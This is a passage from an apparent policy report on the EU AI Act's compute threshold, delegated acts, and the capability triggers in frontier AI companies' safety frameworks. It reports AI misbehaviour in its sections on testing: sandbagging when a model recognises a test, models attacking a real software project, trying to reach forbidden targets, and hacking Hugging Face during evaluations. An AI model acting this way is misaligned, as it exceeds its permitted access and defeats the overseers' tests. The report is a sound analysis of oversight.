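The new threshold of 10^23 operations may also go out of date soon. By Heim and Koessler's figures, that many operations cost about $70,000 in 2024. At the usual rate of decline, they would cost about $35,000 in late 2026, which many small companies could afford, although the duties at this level are fairly light.

The guidelines also specify details of counting that the American statutes leave open. If a developer uses a model to write private training text, those operations count, even for text the developer discards. Failed experiments and safety tests do not count. Training a larger model in order to distil a smaller one from it does not count towards the smaller model's total either, so developers can still use distillation to stay below the line. The guidelines count all operations equally, whereas the American chip rules weight them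 by the bit length of the numbers involved. The guidelines allow estimates to be off by up to 30%.

### One model through the procedure

Suppose a company plans an invented model, Elm, with 120 billion parameters, and will train it on 12 trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. For a model of this type, the guidelines estimate training compute as

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For Elm this gives 6 × (1.2 × 10^11) × (1.2 × 10^13), or about 8.6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the line. But the company also plans to spend 1.4 × 10^24 operations on reinforcement learning and 1.0 × 10^24 on generating practice problems. The total is about 1.1 × 10^25, so the Act presumes that Elm has high-impact capabilities.

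The company must make this estimate before the main pretraining run begins. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, it then has two weeks to notify the Commission. The notice must give the figure and explain how the company reached it.

In the same notice, the company can argue that Elm is exceptional and poses no systemic risk. Its best argument would be that Elm is less capable than the most advanced models, which it could support with benchmark results or forecasts. The company carries the burden of proof, and it cannot rely on safeguards it has added or plans to add, because the Commission regards those as ways of managing a risk that still exists. The stricter duties apply while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission accepts it, the duties end when it tells the company, but the company must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

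Elm's developer would have a reasonable case in late 2026, because the Commission considers how far a model exceeds the line, and Elm barely exceeds it. But compute alone could not settle the question, since some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier that year used less than 10^26 operations.

If the company found a more efficient method of reinforcement learning that needed only 2.6 × 10^23 operations, its total would be 9.9 × 10^24 and it would no longer have to notify anyone. If Elm then turned out to match the leading models, officials would have to gather evidence and designate it. The company could ask them to reconsider after six months if it had new reasons. It would also have to keep counting operations after release, because the guidelines treat a model and its later versions from the same developer as one model. A further 2 × 10^23 operations of post-training would take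 Elm over the line.

### Models that somebody else has modified

The guidelines treat a company that modifies another company's model as the provider of a new model if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original compute, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations if the original model poses systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 otherwise. The Commission tied the rule to the original model's compute because training on the same amount of extra data takes more operations for a larger model.

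One third is a high threshold. Meta's Llama 3.1 took about 4 × 10^25 operations to train, so a modification would have to use more than 1.3 × 10^25 to cross it. A company could therefore use more compute to adapt Llama than it takes to bring a new model under the strict regime, and still have no obligations. The Commission concedes that few modifications reach a third at present, but says it wrote the rule for future growth. Smaller modifications can still be dangerous, however. *Beyond Training* notes that fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards.

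The rule also leaves a gap near the 10^25 line. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and another modifies it using 2 × 10^24 more. Under the guidelines' counting rules, the modified model's total is 1.1 × 10^25, which is over the line. But the second company added less than a third of the original model's compute, so it is not a provider, and the first company's model was below the line. On a literal reading, neither company has to notify the Commission.

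### Who may change the line, and how

Article 51(3) lets the Commission amend the thresholds, including the line at 10^25 operations, and add benchmarks and other indicators. It does so through delegated acts, which are binding legislation adopted under a power granted by statute. Article 52(4) lets it amend the criteria in Annex XIII in the same way.

The Act's final wording is stronger than an earlier draft's. The negotiators' *GPAI Compromise proposal* (December 2023) stated that the Commission "is empowered to adopt" delegated acts, whereas the Act states that it "shall adopt" them "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". Pinsent Masons calls this a statutory duty. The Commission has described it both as an option and as a duty. Its *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) stated that it "may update" the threshold, while its *General FAQ* states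 that it "must adjust this threshold when necessary". The Act sets no date and leaves the Commission to judge when a change is necessary.

Article 97 sets the procedure, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XI* reproduces the article as amended in 2026. The table also includes the usual public comment period and the majorities that the EU treaties require for an objection.

| Step | Who acts | Time allowed |
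|---|---|---|
| Draft the act and consult experts named by member states | Commission | No limit |
| Comment on the draft | Anyone | Usually four weeks |
| Object to the adopted act | Parliament, by a majority of all its members, or Council, by a qualified majority | Three months, or six if either asks for more time |

The act enters into force if neither Parliament nor the Council, which represents the member states' governments, objects. It can enter into force early if both confirm that they will not object. Either body can block an act but not amend it, so if Parliament wanted 3 × 10^25, it could not substitute that number for a proposed 10^26. Either body can also revoke the power at any time. The power runs for five years from August 2024 and then renews automatically unless one of them opposes this.

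The last stage alone therefore takes three to six months in most cases. If the compute needed for a given ability falls three- to tenfold a year, it falls by a factor of 1.7 to 3.2 in six months. That delay is tolerable if officials set the threshold with some margin.

The limits on this power matter more than the delay. The Commission cannot change the definition in Article 3(64), so it cannot make the line track a fixed level of danger. It is also unclear whether it could abandon training compute altogether, because Article 51(3) lets it "amend" thresholds but only "supplement" the other indicators. It would be legally safer to keep the compute line and add a capability test, which would bring in models like the cheaper version of Elm.

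### Which way the line should move

The European Commission's explanatory *Recital 111* calls 10^25 an "initial threshold" and gives reasons to adjust it, such as algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, while more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it because it makes computing cheaper.

The Act's definition is relative to the most advanced models, which seems to favour raising the threshold. Providers can follow the EU's code of practice to show compliance. According to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the experts who wrote the code's safety chapter assumed that the strict duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. Well over a hundred models are likely to pass 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, so most of those above the threshold will not be among the most advanced in any ordinary sense.

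The obvious new number would be 10^26, which the American states already use. Kaplan's disclosure shows that if the Commission had adopted it in 2025, most of Anthropic's 2026 models, including leading ones, would have fallen outside the presumption. Because the Commission left the line at 10^25, the presumption still covered any of those models that used more operations than that. There is no sign that the Commission left the line alone for this reason, since the figures became public only in December 2026. Still, they are a reason not to raise the line without also adding a capability test.

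### Two years without a change

The threshold was still 10^25 operations in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, and *Beyond Training* listed it as in force that September. The Commission does not appear to have adopted a delegated act on it since. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one.

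The Commission received outside advice through its in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, which ran a pool of experts from September 2024 to June 2025. The pool produced six studies (European Commission, 2025), including one on compute thresholds co-written by Lennart Heim, who also co-wrote the 2024 proposal to use compute as a first filter. In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommend adjusting the threshold through regular reviews, with continuing assessment by regulators and expert groups. They also propose that developers notify the Commission when they commit resources to pretraining. The guidelines adopted a similar starting point, but the Commission has not adopted the regular reviews.

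The Act also created a scientific panel of independent experts. The panel can advise on which models pose systemic risk and can send the Commission a formal "qualified alert" about a particular model, which may lead the Commission to designate it as a systemic-risk model. The panel doesn't seem to have published a recommendation on where the line should be.

The European Parliament and the Council did not change the threshold when they amended the Act in 2026. Their *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, partly because technical standards were late, and banned systems made to produce sexual images of people without their consent. It left Articles 51 to 55 and Annex XIII unchanged. It rewrote Article 97 but kept the Commission's power to change the threshold.

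The Commission proposed these amendments in November 2025, and they took effect eight months later, in July 2026. That is very quick for EU legislation. When governments and Parliament agree that a change is urgent, a full amendment can take only a little longer than a delegated act might.

Article 112 of the Act requires the Commission to assess every year whether the list of prohibited practices needs amending. No such yearly duty applies to the 10^25 threshold. Public anger over sexual deepfakes probably did more than the yearly assessment to bring about the new ban, but the assessment at least obliges officials to consider whether the list should change.

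### What a fixed timetable achieves

In 1977, the US Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require the EPA to review its limits for common air pollutants by the end of 1980 and every five years after that. A committee of seven independent scientists, the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, reviews the evidence and recommends changes. The EPA may depart from the committee's advice but has to explain why.

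| Pollutant | Years in which the EPA set or reviewed the limit | Longest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | 1978, 2008, 2016 | 30 years |
| Ozone | 1979, 1993, 1997, 2008, 2015, 2020 | 14 years |
| Fine particles | 1997, 2006, 2012, 2020, 2024 | 9 years |

Only two of the eleven intervals in the table lasted five years or less: ozone from 1993 to 1997, and fine particles from 2020 to 2024. The ozone review of 2020 missed its deadline by less than three months, and the other eight reviews were late by a year or more.

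The deadlines still mattered because people could sue over them. In *Environmental Defense Fund v. Thomas* (1989), a federal appeals court held that judges could order the EPA to decide whether to revise a limit, but not what to decide. The American Lung Association won such an order in 1994, which led to the first limit on fine particles in 1997. A Missouri environmental group sued over lead in 2004. In 2008, the EPA completed that review under a court order and cut the thirty-year-old limit to a tenth of its former level.

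Similarly, the scientific committee could not set the limit itself, but its published advice made a weak decision easier to challenge. In 2006 the EPA kept its annual limit for fine particles at 15 micrograms per cubic metre of air, although the committee had recommended 13 or 14. A federal appeals court found in 2009 that the agency had not adequately explained why 15 was safe enough, and in 2012 the EPA lowered the limit to 12.

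A review can also finish nearly on time and still be done poorly. In 2018 the EPA dismissed a panel of specialists that had been helping its clean air advisory committee review fine particles, and the committee said the next year that it lacked the expertise to do the work alone. The agency finished its reviews of particles and ozone in December 2020 and left both limits unchanged. A new administration reopened the particle review and lowered the limit to 9 micrograms per cubic meter in 2024.

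Five years between reviews would be far too long for a compute threshold. If efficiency triples each year, the compute needed for a given ability falls 243-fold in that time, and if efficiency grows tenfold each year, it falls 100,000-fold. A yearly review would suit the technology better. It might also be easier to keep to than the EPA's schedule, since the EPA has to assess thousands of health studies for each review and there is much less evidence on training compute.

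McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, searched American environmental, health and safety programmes for rules that officials had designed to improve with experience. They looked for programmes that had committed in advance to revisit a rule and had organised an effort to produce new knowledge to inform the review. They found few programmes with both, and air quality was one of their main examples. After the EPA set its first limit on fine particles, Congress paid for a large research programme on their health effects, and later reviews drew on the results.

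The AI Act meets half of this standard. Providers' notifications and the Joint Research Centre's studies supply new knowledge, but there is no deadline for using it. California requires a yearly review but gives the reviewing department no power to act on its findings.

### A European deadline that the Commission missed

A deadline can help courts enforce a duty to adopt delegated acts. A 2012 EU regulation on biocides, chemicals that kill pests and germs, required the Commission to adopt scientific criteria for identifying substances that disrupt hormones by 13 December 2013. The Commission missed the deadline, having decided after objections from industry to study their economic impact first. Sweden sued, and in *Sweden v Commission* (2015) the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had broken the law. The judges found that the duty was clear and unconditional, and that nothing in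 the regulation required an economic study. The Commission adopted the criteria in 2017, almost four years late.

A government would find it much harder to bring the same case over the 10^25 line. The biocides regulation set a deadline. The final text of Article 51(3) says the Commission "shall" change the line, but only "when necessary", so the duty is weaker than "shall" suggests. The Commission could answer that a change is not yet necessary, and judges would probably be reluctant to overrule it on a technical question that experts disagree about.

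### The case for delegation and the case against

The counting rules are the best evidence for delegation in the European case. Few legislators could say whether discarded practice problems should count toward a training total, and any answer they put into law might be wrong within a year. The Commission had specialist advice, corrected its draft within three months, and can revise the rules whenever practice changes. Delegation worked well here partly because the questions were technical and the stakes for any one company were modest.

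Moving the line itself changes which companies bear the burden of the law. EU treaties allow lawmakers to delegate only the "non-essential" elements of a statute, and one can argue that the choice of who faces the strict duties is essential. The veto answers much of this objection, because Parliament and the Council see every change before it takes effect and can block it. American lawmakers have no comparable simple veto over most agency rules. But Parliament and the Council can't use the veto to make the Commission act.

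Companies also have a fair interest in knowing the rules in advance. A developer may plan a training run many months before it ends, and a lower line could impose new duties partway through. A transition period would mostly solve this. When the duties for general-purpose models first applied in August 2025, the Act gave models already on the market two more years to comply, and a delegated act could do something similar. Capability tests are harder to plan for, because a developer cannot know a model's score before the model exists. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, accepts compute as an imperfect measure "for now" and argues that benchmarks saturate too quickly to give legal certainty and should be optional.

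Delegation also means that lobbying gets less public attention. A new threshold in a delegated act matters greatly to perhaps twenty companies and hardly at all to anyone else, so officials will hear mostly from those companies. In the biocides case, such pressure helped delay a decision for years. Companies lobby parliaments too, as the changes to SB 53 showed, but parliamentary debates attract more attention.

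On the evidence so far, inaction is the more serious problem. American export officials changed their limits often, but manufacturers with products to sell were pressing them to do so. The Commission has had calls for an update but has no deadline, so it can always wait for better evidence. It also faces criticism whichever way it moves the line, because raising it would look like a concession to industry and lowering it would add to the burden on European start-ups.

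If the Commission had to decide every year whether to change the threshold, and publish its reasons, it would find it harder to put off a decision. It could still keep 10^25, but it would have to say which models it believed the threshold covered and which it missed, and others could dispute the answer. The scientific panel could give its own view first, as the air quality committee does. Making this duty binding would require an amendment to the Act, but the Commission could start publishing yearly decisions without one.

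## Named dangerous capabilities as triggers

The Commission could add a capability test to its compute threshold. The largest AI developers already apply such tests to their own models. Under their safety frameworks, a model that can do a specified dangerous thing, such as help an amateur make a biological weapon, needs stronger safeguards however much compute its training took. The frameworks began as voluntary documents, but *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI policy research group GovAI, describes them as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework and comply with it. *Trust but Verify* explains that the law leaves companies to design their own risk management and lets the state check what they disclose. Companies therefore largely choose their own capability triggers.

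### How three companies word their thresholds

The table paraphrases the main thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). OpenAI's framework has two levels. A model at High needs safeguards before release, and a model at Critical also needs them during development.

| Ability | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, April 2026 |
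|---|---|---|---|
| Known biological or chemical weapons | Significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use them | High: gives novices meaningful help | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add harm on a severe scale |
| New biological or chemical weapons | Replaces scarce world-class experts for a well-funded team | Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological one without human help | No separate level |
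| Cyberattack | None | High: automates attacks on reasonably hardened targets. Critical: exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems unaided | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add harm on a severe scale |
| AI research | Replaces all the company's researchers at competitive cost, or doubles the pace of progress | High: equals a good mid-career assistant for every researcher. Critical: makes a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Substantially accelerates progress, or fully automates any research team's work |
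| Manipulation | None | None | Substantially changes beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings (exploratory) |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind could reach different conclusions about the same model. If AI tripled the pace of a company's research progress, the speed-up would pass Anthropic's threshold of a doubling but fall short of the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's Critical level. Google DeepMind's threshold uses the word "substantially", which a threefold speed-up might or might not satisfy.

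The biological thresholds measure models against a fixed baseline, a useful feature that the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities lacks. OpenAI measures a model's help to novices against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind measures it against a world without generative AI. For new weapons, Anthropic uses the best models of 2023. Suppose one model raises an amateur's chance of success from 1% to 10%, and a model released the next year raises it to 12%. The second model adds eleven percentage points over the fixed baseline but only two over its predecessor, so comparing it with its predecessor would make it look harmless.

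The safeguards are less fixed than the thresholds. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, provided it says so publicly and stays more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind also considers what other public models can do. A rival's release can therefore lower the standard while the danger grows, as with the 2025 export rule on model weights.

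### One ability through several versions

The trigger for automated AI research has changed more between versions than the triggers for most of the other abilities. According to its public log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) separated two levels in March 2025. The lower is fully automating entry-level research work, and the higher is dramatically accelerating AI progress. On 10 February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower level, but added that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and took "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

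Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy. The current thresholds include no entry-level one, only full replacement of the research staff or dramatic acceleration. Anthropic's main stated reason for the rewrite was that one company cannot keep the world safe by pausing if its competitors carry on. It also began publishing regular risk reports and added a threshold for AI systems with enough access and independence to sabotage important work, which covers some of the same concern. But the lower threshold disappeared soon after the company found that it could barely tell whether a model had crossed it, and a statute that had copied the 2025 wording would have kept the threshold.

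Anthropic had to correct the new wording within six weeks. The wording referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one, which readers could take to mean either twice the progress or twice the productivity of researchers. Anthropic said in April that it meant progress. In its policy's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, which together give a ninefold gain. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity would probably achieve much less, because research also needs chips and time for experiments.

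The threshold also requires that AI research automation be a plausible cause of much of the speed-up. This condition matters because progress can accelerate for other reasons, such as more staff or computing power. But it also means that measuring the speed-up isn't enough to decide whether the threshold has been met, because people can disagree about the cause.

OpenAI used to have a single category called Model Autonomy. In April 2025 it split the category into three and kept firm thresholds for only one, AI self-improvement. The other two, long-range autonomy and the ability to replicate and survive without human help, became research topics. So did nuclear weapons, which OpenAI said it could not study fully outside a classified setting. It dropped persuasion because the harms did not fit its definition of severe, which starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions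 of dollars in damage. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* assigned persuasion to other policies, such as limits on using OpenAI's products for political campaigning.

Google DeepMind moved in a similar direction on autonomy. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* listed autonomy as a risk area in May 2024. By February 2025, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, the emphasis had shifted to misuse and deceptive alignment, in which a model hides its real aims. The current version combines such risks with AI research in one category but keeps a threshold for manipulation, the ability OpenAI dropped.

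### Tests that the leading models pass

A capability threshold needs a test, and the test usually goes out of date before the threshold does. General benchmarks suggest how quickly this can happen. When Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in November 2024, the best models solved under 2% of them. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, had forecast 32% by the end of 2026 and was more optimistic than most, but models reached 94% by September.

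Humanity's Last Exam covers many academic disciplines. The best score in the paper that introduced it was 8% (Phan and colleagues, 2025, *Humanity's Last Exam*). In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported that Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools. The exam's makers have issued a refined version with 1,000 questions, but Claude Opus 5.5 had scored 68% on that version by October, according to Artificial Analysis.

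Unlike those two benchmarks, hacking tests measure a dangerous ability, and they have become too easy for models just as fast. The British government's AI Security Institute tests advanced models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended range. By 1 December two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had compromised its hardest range in every run they completed. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) describes that range as a hardened network with no deliberately planted way in.

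The models faced no active defenders, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start, so they might do worse against a real company. Even so, the hardest range lasted less than eight months after a model first beat the easy one. It can no longer show which leading models are able to break in, though evaluators can still use it to compare models by cost, which had a median of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

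OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a similar problem. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the material in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public between June and August 2026. During this test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. The new test will go out of date too, because later models can train on the published details of those 20 flaws.

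The rating scale can also run out of levels. OpenAI first treated a model as High for cybersecurity in February 2026, and it rated Astra Critical on 1 September. The scale has no level above Critical, so a far stronger successor would receive the same rating. That is fine if the duties at Critical are enough for any model, but OpenAI wrote those duties before it had seen a Critical model.

### When a company cannot rule an ability out

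A model's failure on a test means little unless the testers have drawn out the best it can do, which researchers call elicitation. When Anthropic reviewed the first year of its policy in October 2024, it found that some of its tests had omitted basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought the risk of a large underestimate was low. But repeated attempts can make a great difference when an attacker can easily see which one worked. If a model succeeds on 5% of independent attempts, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

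1 − 0.95^n

which is 40% for ten attempts and over 99% for a hundred. A tester who tries once will usually record a failure.

OpenAI tries to test what a determined attacker could get from a model. It uses versions that rarely refuse, the most capable settings and the best available supporting software. It still treats each result as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, because others may find better techniques after release. Other companies' written policies have been less thorough. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found rules for updating the policy in 12 companies' documents, but provisions on elicitation (drawing out a model's full capabilities in testing) in only seven.

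As models approach a threshold, testers often reach a stage where they can neither show the ability nor rule it out. Anthropic was at this stage with AI research in February 2026. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 7 August 2026) said that OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra. The company tightened security and paused work that did not meet the new requirements. The finding that Astra had this ability came 25 days later.

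A law has to say what happens in that interval. If the duty begins only when tests show the ability, a company can avoid it by testing poorly, and so has a reason to keep its tests weak. If the duty begins when the company cannot rule the ability out, a company whose model lacks the ability can only gain from better testing. But the trigger then depends partly on the testers' skill, and every leading model may eventually meet it for some ability. For the most serious harms the second version seems better, because a false alarm causes some weeks of delay, while missing a real danger could kill many people.

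### Models that recognise a test

Models can sometimes tell that they are being tested, and may then behave differently. This distorts a capability test only if the model deliberately does worse than it could, which is called sandbagging. A model that recognises a hacking exercise but still performs as well as it can reveals its ability. OpenAI lists sandbagging as a research topic and proposes either finding a test method that overcomes it or assuming a cautious upper limit on the model's real ability. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists in its contents a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance, within the assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

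A model's ability to recognize a test is more damaging when the test measures what the model chooses to do. The AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) replayed a scenario in which Claude Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested. The attack rate alone therefore cannot show whether they had become better behaved or better at spotting the test.

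OpenAI built traps into an exercise to see whether models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the forbidden targets in 56% of tests, and Astra did so in none. That is a large improvement if Astra did not detect the trap, but a model that detected it would also have scored zero.

A trigger based on ability is easier to test than one based on a model's behaviour or aims. Google DeepMind's newest threshold combines the difficulties of testing both. It applies when a model understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company cannot rule out a serious loss of human control. Such a model would also be unusually good at recognising when it is being tested for that threshold.

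### Wording that is too vague or too narrow

A GovAI staff member's review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls that last definition "notably vague" and says it is unclear which tests would decide whether it is met. The reviewer also objects that the company's two thresholds for biological and similar weapons differ only in that one refers to "significant" harm and the other to "severe" harm, a difference the company does not explain. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis.

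The threshold for AI research shows how much room for interpretation such wording leaves. It applies once a model has been used to speed up AI development and progress has accelerated substantially. Google's October 2026 safety report says in a heading that there is no significant end-to-end acceleration. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) adds that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend on Google's internal index, but the company attributed this to computing power and organisational investment. In an interview that The News International reported in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at Google DeepMind, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. His statement and the report's heading may both be true, since a major factor need not produce a large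 acceleration, but an outsider could not tell from them how close Google was to its threshold.

OpenAI's Critical level for hacking is more concrete, but it refers to flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI's published evidence for Astra is mainly work on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. OpenAI was judging its own model and chose the stricter rating, but a company resisting a regulator could argue that two systems are not "many".

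Narrow wording is harder to notice, because nothing happens when a trigger fails to apply. The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face in July did so during internal testing. They did not include Astra, the first model the company rated Critical, so they were below the level at which the framework requires the strictest safeguards during development. Anthropic's policy covers only risks that the company considers catastrophic, and it has no threshold for hacking. Anthropic deals with other risks elsewhere. But Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Anthropic later found evidence of its own models breaching real systems during tests.

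Caputo points out that the EU's AI Act is also worded narrowly because it regulates "models", while the danger may come from systems and agents built around them. An agent can combine a model with software tools, stored notes and copies of itself. Testers who examine only the model could miss what the combination can do.

The prescribed response can go out of date as well. OpenAI's 2025 framework says the company will halt development of a model at Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards, and that it expected to update the framework before any model got that far. In August 2026 the company was still rewriting a document that mostly dates from 2023, according to Axios. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the company needed an approach that went beyond the current framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI rated Astra under the old threshold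 and declared the new safeguards sufficient for release. The company had recognised the danger but was slow to decide what it had to do in response.

### The federal scheme of June 2026

The American government now has its own scheme, with much less public detail than any company framework. A June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that gives the government access to top AI models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that a licensing system has emerged in practice.

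Its evidence is what officials did that summer. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Although the order's text suggests that a developer may decline to take part, one that remembers the June withdrawal would probably not risk declining.

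Little is known about the trigger. The order is aimed at the most advanced models, but a company with the tenth-best model cannot tell from that phrase whether to come forward. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reports that no more detail was available in early November. Developers therefore have no public statement of which test results would lead officials to delay a release, or for how long.

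There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. Developers can train models on published questions, deliberately or by accident. OpenAI concluded in February 2026 that SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark, had lost its value partly for this reason, as Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) explains. A detailed test of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons could also teach people how to make them, and tests on nuclear weapons may involve classified information.

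Those reasons apply much less to the rule than to the questions and answers. A company needs to know which abilities matter and what level of performance triggers a duty, or it cannot plan a release or dispute a decision. Outsiders also need to know the test conditions. The AI Security Institute disclosed the setup error in its December test, so readers can allow for it, but nobody could do so if a secret federal test had the same error. Secrecy also makes it hard to show that officials treat competitors equally, which matters when officials can take a company's best product off the market for almost three weeks.

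Britain's driving theory test is a modest precedent for keeping a test's questions secret while publishing its standards. In 2012 the government stopped using published questions because learners were memorising the answers, but it still publishes the pass mark and the material the test covers. A federal scheme could similarly keep its questions secret and publish its thresholds, procedures and grounds for appeal. American law already gives agencies a reason to publish their rules, because an agency generally cannot penalise people under a rule that it should have published and did not, unless they had actual notice of it. But a company that takes part in a voluntary scheme may find it hard to show that any rule applied.

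### Whether capability triggers outlast compute triggers

The argument for capability triggers is that they still cover dangerous models when training methods improve. A trigger based on the ability to help amateurs make biological weapons would cover any model with that ability, whether it was distilled, relied on inference compute, or fell below the US compute threshold, as most of Anthropic's 2026 models did.

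OpenAI's cyber threshold is some evidence that a good description of a dangerous capability can last. The company had written the current wording by April 2025 and could still apply it to Astra 17 months later. Over the same period, the compute needed for a given ability would have fallen about fivefold if efficiency tripled each year, or 26-fold if it grew tenfold each year.

The companies' thresholds have still changed far more often than the compute thresholds. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* lists four versions of its framework in under two years. Europe's 10^25 compute threshold has not changed. Many of the companies' revisions dealt with procedure, and a company can revise a document more easily than a parliament can amend a statute. But Anthropic removed a threshold, OpenAI removed a category,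 and Google DeepMind (2025) sharpened its definitions, then added a lower tier seven months later. The descriptions of dangerous capabilities seem to last a year or two, and the tests for them some months.

Capability triggers also apply late, because a developer cannot test a model until it exists, and by then an intruder may have stolen the weights. Companies try to address this by testing partly trained models and setting alert levels below the real threshold. Anthropic's first policy required a safety margin large enough for a sixfold increase in scale. In 2024, the company admitted that its tests in one area were not designed to establish that margin, and that its methods could not predict it with confidence.

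The largest requirement of a capability trigger is a permanent testing body. It must build new tests before the old ones become too easy, employ people who know how to draw out a model's abilities, and get access to models before release. Anthropic now says it cannot specify in advance which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. It asks instead for a reasoned case for safety, which someone competent has to judge. Without current tests, a capability trigger catches only the models whose developers choose to report themselves, whereas a compute threshold that nobody updates will still catch some of the right models.

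### Compute first, then tests

Compute and capability triggers can offset each other's weaknesses. In the combined design, training compute serves as a first filter that determines which developers must test their models, and the test results determine which further duties apply. The EU's AI Act comes close to this design by presuming that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities. Caputo expected the number to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests. Officials can use the compute threshold to list which models to examine, which they can't do from the capability definition alone.

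The invented models from the start of the report show what the second step adds. Suppose the law requires testing above 10^25 operations and imposes the strict duties only on models that can carry out the cyberattack. We also add a new model, Fir, trained in year 5 with still better methods.

| Model | Training operations | Must test? | Can carry out the attack? | Strict duties? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
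| Alder | 2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Birch | 2 × 10^25 | Yes | No | No |
| Cedar | 2 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dogwood | 3 × 10^26 | Yes | No | No |
| Fir | 5 × 10^24 | No | Yes | No |

A capability test separates Cedar from Dogwood, which no compute threshold could do. Dogwood's developer pays only for testing, and that cost can be small if the first tests are automated. OpenAI runs cheap automated tests on every covered model and reserves expert studies for models whose scores or other evidence raise doubts. A law could take the same approach. Duties that must begin before a model can be tested, such as securing its weights during training, could still depend on compute.

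Fir remains a problem because it falls below the filter's line and is never tested. It would help if officials could designate models below the line, as the European Commission can, provided they heard about Fir in time. Regulators can also use the test results to decide when to lower the line. If testers find a dangerous ability in a model trained with 10^26 operations, other developers should be able to reach it with 10^25 in about 25 months if training efficiency triples each year, or in 12 months if it increases tenfold each year. Models trained with 10^25 operations should have to be tested by then at the latest. The date could be earlier, since the first developer may have used more compute than it needed.

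## Pretraining loss as a proposed shared limit

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) proposes that AI developers use pretraining loss to agree on limits to their own progress. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so it reflects the result of training, while a compute threshold measures the computation used.

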